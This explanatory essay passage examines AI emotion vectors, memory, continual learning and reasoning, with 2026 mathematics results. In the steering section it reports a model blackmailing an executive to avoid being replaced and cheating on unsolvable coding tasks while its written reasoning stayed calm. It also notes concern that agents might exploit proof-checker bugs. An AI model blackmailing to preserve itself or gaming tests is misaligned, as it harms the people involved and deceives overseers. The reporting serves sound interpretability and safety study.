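The vectors responded to meaning as well as to words. In a message from a user who said he had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous made the vector for "afraid" more active. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main difference between vectors closely matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match).

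This match is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a similar arrangement in Google's Gemma 2, but much of it was already present in the numbers that stand for single words, before the model had done any processing. A dictionary arranged by meaning would also put "grief" near "sadness". Hollowell's result does show that the arrangement comes from learning to predict text, because he used a version of Gemma that had no training as an assistant. Representing that a customer is angry helps a model predict what she will write next. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) also found the pleasant-unpleasant pattern in two small models, though the difference between calm and intense emotions was much fainter.

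Stronger evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues first had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities started with equal ratings, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

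They then put an early version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials without steering, in 72% with a small amount of "desperate" added, and in none with the same amount of "calm". With a lot of anger added, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter summary, notes that the released version rarely blackmails.

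The result was similar on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they boosted it. Part of the explanation is that steering makes the model write like a desperate character, who would naturally cheat, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as machinery for modelling characters. But in some of these trials, the vector changed what the model did without making its words sound desperate, since its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.

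So the model has internal states that perform some of the functions of emotion, which functional tests alone could not show. But this isn't mechanistic replication, because the states work differently from human ones. A woman who gets terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful advertisement, whereas Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and any character in a story. The researchers looked for a lasting mood and found no convincing sign of one. The model may instead recompute the appropriate emotion from earlier text each time.

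As with the small network's method for adding on a clock, nobody designed the emotion vectors, and researchers found them only after the model was already using them.

### Whether feeling needs a body

Mechanisms like these could in principle operate without any feeling at all. Olkowski argues that computers can't feel because feeling depends on the body, and she draws on Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who both trace it to the brainstem. The argument from the body can be put like this:

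1. Feelings tell a living thing how well it is keeping itself alive. Hunger signals a lack of food, and fear signals danger.
2. Only something with a body to keep alive can have such feelings.
3. A language model has no such body.

Therefore a language model has no feelings.

To support the link between feeling and the brainstem, Solms argues that animals and people can be conscious without a cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and reasoning. If he is right, skill at language and reasoning is poor evidence of feeling, so a model that talks well doesn't necessarily feel anything. But this shows only that the brainstem is enough for feeling in animals, and doesn't rule out that something else could produce feeling too.

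Functionalists object to this because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, pain is whatever state results from injury, is hard to ignore and makes a creature protect itself. Most people would accept that an octopus can be in pain, even though its brain is very different from ours. Functionalists argue that if pain doesn't require a brain like ours, perhaps it doesn't require flesh either.

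A functionalist doesn't have to conclude that today's models feel anything. Claude's "desperate" vector influences decisions, as human desperation does, but it doesn't seem to last and it isn't tied to one individual. A functionalist who thinks desperation must have both features can still say that Claude lacks it.

The two sides may also be closer than they look. If a body matters because it can run down or break, and its owner has to prevent this, then a robot that monitored its own battery and damage might qualify. Those who think a body is necessary could reply that a flat battery isn't like death, because someone can recharge it. Nobody has an experiment that would decide between them, and Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave the question of experience open.

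### Whether superintelligence needs emotion

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a superintelligence would need to perform most of the functions of emotion, but not in the way the brain does. A system that paid as much attention to a spelling mistake as to a fire alarm would not outperform people in virtually all domains.

Marking options as good or bad is something that very simple programs can do. Imagine one that plays the Iowa gambling task with a single number for each deck. All four numbers start at zero, and after each card the program updates the number for that deck:

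new value = old value + 0.1 × (payoff − old value)

After eight cards from each deck, B has a value of about 57 and D about 28, so B looks better, as it does to people. The ninth card from B wins $100 but loses $1,250, which lowers B's value to about −64. D's one loss lowers its value only to about 8. A program that usually picks the deck with the highest value will now prefer D to B, without having a body, an understanding of the game, or anything we would call fear of deck B.

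The reward signal in AI training plays a similar part. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, much as relief or pride does for a person. But the reward usually acts only during training, because the weights stay fixed afterwards, so it can't signal that something has just become urgent while the model is in use. Internal states like the "desperate" vector seem to serve some of that purpose instead. Engineers also often reduce the reward to one score for a finished answer, while people have many built-in signals, including pain, curiosity and shame, that apply to almost everything they do.

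Adam Marblestone, who thinks that the brain's reward functions are the key to how it learns, would say that the second difference matters a lot. If he is right, AI's biggest emotional gap is the lack of signals that let a child learn from a few burnt fingers and disapproving looks, and it has little to do with sympathy. Finding good substitutes for those signals could take a long time. But engineers could look for them by trial and error, as they have for most of what works in AI, and they wouldn't necessarily have to copy the brain's signals.

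More emotion wouldn't always help. Desperation made Claude cheat, and enough anger made it ruin its own plan. A system that could set priorities without panicking might do better than people at many jobs.

Having feelings would matter to an AI's performance only where they are part of the service, as when someone wants a friend to be sad with her. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few such exceptions, since it requires outperforming humans in "virtually all" domains.

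## How people and AI systems store and use experience

Memory is the second capacity the mapping argument depends on. AI systems have good substitutes for some kinds of memory and poor ones for others.

A nurse in her second week at a new hospital uses several kinds of memory. Working memory keeps a dose in her mind for the few seconds it takes to write it down. Episodic memory records events, such as her first day on the ward. Semantic memory holds facts, such as what insulin does, usually without her remembering when she learned them. Procedural memory holds skills, such as finding a vein, which she improved with practice and may struggle to explain.

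### What the patient H.M. lost and kept

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. Scoville removed tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. Molaison's seizures became much rarer, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events.

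H.M.'s working memory survived his operation. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, he could hold information for about 30 seconds. He also kept the semantic memory he already had, and his vocabulary did not change significantly over the next 48 years. But he learned almost none of the words that entered the dictionary after his operation.

He could still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. *Neuroscience's famed patient dies*, in The Scientist, recounts that he believed each attempt was his first, yet started every day better than the day before. After a perfect tracing he told her, "I thought this would be difficult." Later tests showed that he kept the skill for nearly a year.

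Skill and memory for facts aren't as separate as textbooks suggest. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, so he was still using facts, even if he soon forgot them. He could also draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation. He had evidently learned the layout very slowly, with what remained of his brain, as he walked through the rooms thousands of times.

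### Fast and slow learning

H.M. kept his childhood memories but lost much of the 11 years before the operation, so the hippocampus can't be where the brain keeps everything for good. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this with two systems that learn at different speeds:

1. The hippocampus records a new experience almost at once.
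2. Later, often during sleep, it reactivates the memory in the cortex.
3. Each reactivation changes the connections in the cortex a little, in between reactivations of other memories.
4. After enough repetitions, the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

The hippocampus can learn quickly because its memories hardly overlap. In the cortex, memories of similar things share many connections, which helps people recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog but makes it risky to write new memories there directly. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* gives the example of someone who learns something new about her own dog and doesn't want to apply it to all dogs. A large, sudden change to the shared connections would alter what she knows about every dog.

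McClelland and colleagues got much of this from the successes and failures of artificial neural networks, which have the same problem with sudden changes. In this case brain researchers learned from AI, whereas under the mapping argument AI researchers would have to wait for brain science.

The theory has held up fairly well. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* notes that recordings from animals show patterns of hippocampal activity repeating at high speed during rest and sleep. But *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* says that people can learn how events relate to one another within minutes, which a slow cortex couldn't do alone. The hippocampus may do some of this learning itself. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* goes further, arguing that there is too little evidence for two memory systems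 with different speeds.

### How the brain stores a memory

Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, yet the patient still has their old memories afterwards. A long-term memory must therefore be a lasting physical change, and most neuroscientists look for it in the synapses. Since 2012, researchers have been able to label the neurons in an animal's hippocampus that take part in a memory, then make the animal recall it by stimulating those neurons with light. They have since erased memories and created false ones.

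Finding the neurons involved in a memory doesn't show which change in them stores the information. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Other possible mechanisms, which could replace or supplement these, include chemical changes inside the neuron, changes in how readily it fires and changes in the insulation around its fibres. The survey found no consensus on how much detail a scan would have to capture to read a memory.

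Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called spines. In hippocampal neurons, these spines disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something else in the tissue must preserve their positions. This finding is especially hard to reconcile with the simple view that synapses store memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, concluded that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

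The neuroscientists in the survey also estimated when a human whole brain emulation would arrive. Their median date was about 2125, much later than the Allen Institute's "few decades". Fewer than one in twelve of those invited replied, and nobody has a good record of forecasting a century ahead. Still, the experts' disagreement gives some support to the mapping argument's second premise, as it did for emotion.

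### What AI systems have instead

A language model's weights function as semantic memory and partly as procedural memory. They store facts about insulin, for example, and the ability to write a working program. The model learns both slowly, from huge numbers of mixed examples, much as the cortex does in McClelland and colleagues' theory.

The context window is the closest thing a language model has to working memory, although it holds far more than a person can keep in mind and doesn't fade after 30 seconds. The nearest substitute for episodic memory is a set of files outside the model. An agent can save notes and old conversations, search them later, and copy the relevant passages into the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

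An agent with good notes is almost the reverse of H.M., who got better at drawing in the mirror but couldn't remember having done it. The agent can look up every earlier attempt, but its weights stay fixed during use, so practice doesn't make the underlying model more skilled. The notes may still improve its results, just as spoken instructions helped H.M., but the agent lacks a good way to turn recent experience into lasting skill.

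### How much fits in a context window

A token is about 0.75 of an English word, so a window of one million tokens holds 750,000 words. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day, from reading and conversation together, would reach that total in 25 days:

1,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 30,000 = 25

Leading models usually have a context window of one million tokens. EconoTimes (2026) gives that figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has about the same. Some smaller companies offer much more. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of four million tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) describes Protea, whose maker says its ten-million-token window is among the largest available. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley,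 2026) reports on a system that can draw on 120 million tokens, but it does so by selecting relevant information from a built-in memory, so the figure isn't quite comparable with the others.

| System | Tokens | Words | Days at 30,000 words a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 750,000 | 25 |
| SubQ Savant | 4 million | 3 million | 100 |
| Protea | 10 million | 7.5 million | 250 |
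| 0GM-2.0 (built-in memory) | 120 million | 90 million | 3,000 |

Protea's window covers about eight months, up from 25 days, and 0GM-2.0's memory covers more than eight years. These figures include only words, but a person also takes in faces, sounds and what her hands are doing.

They are also a poor guide to how long an agent can work, because agents use tokens much faster than people do. Mirendil (2026), a company that builds AI research tools, describes ten million tokens as "enough for days of an agent's work". One reason is that the agent's own output takes up space. In Gemini 4 Argon, for example, the input, the model's thinking and its answers all share one window.

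A longer context window also requires more computation. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so four times as much text needs about 16 times as many comparisons. SubQ Savant reduces this work by comparing only selected positions. According to Subquadratic, each attention layer needs 575 times fewer operations at four million tokens as a result.

Models also don't always make good use of what is in their context window. They have tended to get "lost in the middle", using the beginning and end of a long text accurately but losing track of material in between. SubQ Savant scored 92.6% at its full length on RULER, which tests finding and combining information, but 68% on LongBench V2, which tests understanding and reasoning over texts of up to two million tokens.

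0GM-2.0 shows both the value and the limits of a large memory store. In 0G Labs' own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on seven of ten long-memory benchmarks, although both rivals had a search system to help them. Two of the three benchmarks it lost favour knowledge memorised in training, and its good record of the conversation could not make up for knowing less about the world.

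### Why networks forget

Engineers could instead let experience change a model's weights. In continual learning, a system keeps learning from experience after training has ended, and it retains both the new knowledge and the old. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989.

For example, suppose a network with only two weights predicts how many cups of food a dog needs. It uses a "dog" weight for every dog and adds a "small" weight if the dog is small.

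1. The network has learned that a small dog needs two cups. Both weights are 1, and 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The engineer now trains it only on a big dog that needs three cups. The network predicts 1, which is too low.
3. Gradient descent raises the "dog" weight to 3. It leaves the "small" weight alone, since the big dog isn't small.
4. The network is now right about the big dog, but it predicts 3 + 1 = 4 cups for the small one.

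The old example had no effect on the loss, so training did nothing to preserve the network's correct answer to it. In a large model, each weight affects a vast number of answers, so a change that improves one can make many others worse. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes the same problem in a speech recognition network, where quickly teaching it one new word would overwrite words it had already learned.

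The network has room for both facts. With a "dog" weight of 3 and a "small" weight of −1, it would be right about both dogs, but training on the big dog alone doesn't lead to those weights.

### Remedies for forgetting

Replay means mixing old examples with new ones. If the engineer alternates between the two dogs, gradient descent settles on 3 and −1. The hippocampus is thought to provide this kind of replay for the cortex during sleep.

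*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tested replay on a model with two billion weights as it learned a series of tasks in managing computing resources. Without protection against forgetting, the model's average shortfall on one series was 0.51 to 0.53, worse than the 0.41 from simply copying the answer to the most similar training example. With replay, the measure of forgetting never rose above 0.07, and the model did nearly as well as one trained on everything at once. The result is impressive for such a simple remedy, but it comes from one small model, and replay requires storing the old data, which privacy rules may forbid.

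Another remedy is to protect important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods *DYNA* (2026) lists, adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. If the penalty in the dog example is as strong as the pull of the new fact, the "dog" weight stops at 2. The network then predicts two cups for the big dog and three for the small one, so it has half learned the new fact and half forgotten the old one. Real networks have many more weights and may have some to spare, but keeping old knowledge still conflicts with learning new facts.

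A third approach leaves the main weights unchanged and puts new knowledge in a separate module. *DYNA* stores it in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. Because the model isn't trained again, it can't forget what it has learned, but it doesn't become more skilled either. Engineers can also train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which reduces forgetting but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

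Finally, some systems update their weights during use. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that collects a model's experiences as it works, along with feedback on the results, and repeatedly trains the model on them. The system uses replay as well. Researchers have also built small models with a memory module whose weights change as the model reads.

It is less clear how well these remedies work for the largest models. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes experiments by Luo and colleagues in which models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on. The loss got worse as model size increased from one billion to seven billion weights. But developers put far larger models through several rounds of post-training and still improve them, so forgetting seems manageable for a team that has the old data and time to check the results. Doing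 this automatically every night for one customer's agent is harder.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of continual learning will delay transformative AI. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, rather than because of raw intelligence. Language models don't improve on the job like this, and he saw no obvious way to make them do so within a few years.

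He compares using a language model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. The teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone, so nobody learns to play, however good the notes become.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were poor for the first few paragraphs but improved after he rewrote them. By the end of the session it had a subtle sense of his style, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't fix this. A coding agent would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

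Models' inability to learn on the job is a much better argument for delay than the mapping argument, because workers rely on this kind of learning every day. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories supports this argument. It also suggests a shorter delay. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and in December 2025 he wrote that this might take another five to ten years. He expects enormous gains once it happens, since copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

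He also questioned why AI companies spend heavily on training models to use particular software, such as Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces his argument that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But the training could be worthwhile even if each copy of a model could learn Excel by itself, because a company can train a model once and then run a million copies.

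### Can notes and retraining stand in for it?

In a comment on Patel's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested that developers could start by clumsily retraining a model every week, and eventually every day, on data from its work. He expected AI to speed up AI research, so that better methods would follow sooner than Patel thought.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. In his view, AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples to learn the same thing, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking. He also thought AI failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software engineering, he wrote, models couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they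 were bad agents or confused.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) suggests that written notes can help an AI agent solve more tasks without making it reliable. The paper tested an agent based on Mistral Large on 97 tasks, with the model's weights frozen. The agent succeeded on 6.4% of single tries without notes, 10.3% with notes from its own experience and 17.0% with notes from instruction. The instruction notes also helped it solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes. But the share of tasks it solved on all four tries was 3.1% in all three conditions. Its single-try success rose to 28.9% when it read notes accumulated by another model, Sonnet, so the quality of the notes matters a great deal.

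The stronger agents of 2026 can stay useful on one job for much longer than three hours. According to a Chinese news report, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), Google's model worked alone overnight to speed up an open-source project and helped engineers restructure tens of millions of lines of Chrome's code in weeks instead of months. Mirendil says its agents write code and run experiments for days at a time. The translation of Bun took under two weeks. Greenblatt's diagnosis therefore looks right for programming, where agents improved greatly without learning on the job as people do.

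But programming suits agents with poor memories. The code is a detailed record of the work so far, and automatic tests show what is still broken. Patel had made an exception for software largely for this reason. People also supervised some of the longest projects. One Mirendil researcher, working with agents, trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, but was there throughout to remember why earlier attempts had failed.

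Patel's test was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his taste and his audience as well as a human editor would. At 30,000 words a day, a human editor would hear and read 5.4 million words in 180 days, or 7.2 million tokens, which now fits in Protea's context window. Success at coding for two weeks is weak evidence that a model could use those words to edit better. Long contexts and notes have substituted well for continual learning in software work lasting days or weeks, but Patel's argument still holds for months of work that depends on taste or on knowing particular people.

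### Does superintelligence need a human-like memory?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require humanlike memory, which would be a disadvantage in some ways. People forget most of what they read, and an expert can't copy her skill into a colleague's head the way a company can copy a model's weights and notes as often as it likes.

A superintelligence would still need some way to accumulate experience, because much of the knowledge that a hard job requires doesn't exist until someone starts the job. A system that met Genewein and colleagues' standard, doing a decade of expert work in about a year, would have to keep building on its own discoveries. It could keep much of what it learned in notes, just as large research projects rely on papers, data and laboratory records because no member remembers everything. But researchers also get better at choosing experiments by running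 them, and an agent whose weights stay fixed while it works would have to get that improvement from its notes or from retraining.

The retraining could be very inefficient by human standards and still be good enough. Greenblatt expects developers to make up for slow learning with huge amounts of practice, and to spread the cost over many copies. He estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would use about as much as 3,000 lifetimes. He argues that an AI able to learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation would almost immediately become vastly superhuman. He therefore expects AI to take over AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

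## What AI can now work out and where its reasoning fails

Reasoning is the third capacity in the mapping argument, and AI has improved at it much faster than at emotion or memory. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a successor to those models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the best models still give wrong answers to questions about pictures that most people find easy.

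### Four kinds of reasoning

Deduction reaches a conclusion that must be true if its premises are true. A baker uses it when she works out that 12 loaves at 500 grams of flour each will take 6 kilograms. Induction generalises from cases. If her last four batches of flat loaves all came on cold mornings, she uses induction when she expects another on the next cold morning, though she could be wrong.

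Reasoning by analogy means applying an idea from one situation to another with a similar structure. For example, a baker whose dough is rising slowly remembers that yoghurt sets slowly in a cold kitchen because living bacteria make it. Yeast is alive too, so she thinks of warming the dough.

Causal reasoning is about what would happen if something changed. Suppose a baker's records show more flat loaves on cold mornings. The cold may slow the yeast, or a careless apprentice may work the early shift in winter. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes two probabilities. P(flat | cold) is the share of batches that come out flat on cold mornings. P(flat | do(cold)) is the share that would come out flat if the baker chilled the kitchen herself. If the apprentice is to blame, the first is higher than the second, and she can find out by changing only the temperature.

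A finished mathematical proof is pure deduction, but finding one usually also takes induction (guessing at patterns from examples) and analogy (borrowing methods from other problems).

### How reasoning models work

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, which may be too little for a hard problem. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more calculation before it answers, and because the steps stay in its context window, later calculations can build on them. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write these steps, known as a chain of thought.

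The training is a form of reinforcement learning. A common version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes, say, 16 different attempts.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program scores each attempt against the group: score = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.
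4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that every token in the attempts with positive scores becomes a little more likely, and every token in the others a little less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems the model solves only some of the time.

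The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this on a model that had seen no worked examples written for the purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also started to write much longer answers and recheck its own steps without being told to. As with the small network that learned clock arithmetic, the engineers defined what counted as success, and the model developed a method during training.

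Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model think for longer or make many attempts at the same problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that the computation for each of the mathematical results OpenAI published in October 2026 cost between $100 and $1,000.

### Why this training favours answers that can be checked

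The second step of the training needs a program that can check the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project includes a set of unsolved problems whose answers can be checked this way. For example, nobody has published a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

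No program can determine whether a best man's speech is funny. Developers can ask people to rate speeches, but people are slow and disagree. They can also use a second model to rate them, but then the first model may learn to write speeches that get high ratings even if they aren't funny.

Even in mathematics, if a model is rewarded for its final answer, a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a sound argument. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes this weakness. A mathematician or a model writes every step as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this test is far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

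The tasks described as analytical in the narrowness argument are therefore mostly the ones that this training suits best. Part of AI's lead in mathematics and programming may reflect how easily a computer can mark the work, rather than how hard other kinds of thinking are. If so, the lead is weak evidence of how long the rest will take. Progress on speeches might be quick if someone found a good way to mark them, but nobody knows when that will happen.

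### The mathematics of 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the run of results to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

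On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of the problems had full solutions and another 27% had solutions for special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in new mathematical research. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them, an extraordinary rate for problems that professionals had failed to solve.

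The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers spread out. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer further on. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the formula's error:

error < √x × ln x ÷ 8π, for every x above 2,657

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula is off by 38,263, well within the limit of about 1.1 million. Mathematicians could already check cases like this one by counting. The proof shows that the limit holds for every larger number too.

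Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November after working on it with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier area of mathematics and then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge spent months working with the model, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Because the Riemann proof came from an expert and a model working together, the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

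The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, volunteers certified it after four checks:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
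4. The proof is valid according to several independent checkers, written in different programming languages.

The last check uses several programs because any one of them might have a bug. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. His own checker, one of those that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

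On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. They produced a Lean version of the proof the next day. A wave can focus very sharply, as sunlight does under a magnifying glass, but the conjecture says that extreme focusing can't last long, so the wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its peak. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), notes that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation.

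The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is that a shape with room for a needle pointing in every direction can't be as thin as a sheet or a thread, even though it can have zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

Alongside this proof, OpenAI published the model's proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts believed, is false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the number of steps needed to solve one standard NP-hard problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. 杨 reports that hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. Lean confirmed the proof, but P versus NP remains open.

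Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. Turning a globe moves nearly every point on it but leaves the line through the poles in place. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. They wanted to know whether every well-behaved rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must also leave some smaller part of the space in place. An internal Claude model built a rule that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the site Go Check Yourself, reports that the site rebuilt the Lean proof in isolation and that it passed three checkers.

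Companies choose which results to announce, so famous results might give a misleading picture. djbinder therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People or AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four, so the recent pace is about 16 times the record. Counting mentions favours fashionable problems, and some of the results took a lot of human work, but neither could explain most of such a large increase.

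Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's count, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in the October release. The share matters because a long search can turn up a counterexample without much insight, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

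There is also some evidence that AI can reason by analogy. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned that OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The model had probably learned the trick from his papers, but it still had to find where else it would work.

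### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof is part of a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise and simplify it, and use its ideas elsewhere. Only then does the theorem become part of what they know. Hundreds of dense manuscripts could use up the attention this process needs.

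The Riemann proof illustrates their concern. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but mostly don't know why. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

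The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some useful. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI.

DeMillo and Lipton make a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it is weaker as an argument that AI can't reason, because a proof can be valid even if nobody has understood it. Some AI proofs are also readable. The paper on invariant subspaces is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Still, a good mathematician can usually explain why her theorem is true, and a system that outperformed people in virtually all domains would have to explain its results well too.

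### Games without instructions

The problems AI solved in 2026 were new, but the models had read an enormous amount of mathematics. The ARC tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began, measure how well a system handles tasks it can't have studied. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to try actions, see what they do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players, so pressing buttons at random earns very little.

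The games test induction and simple causal reasoning. Pressing a button to see what changes is an experiment, like warming the dough.

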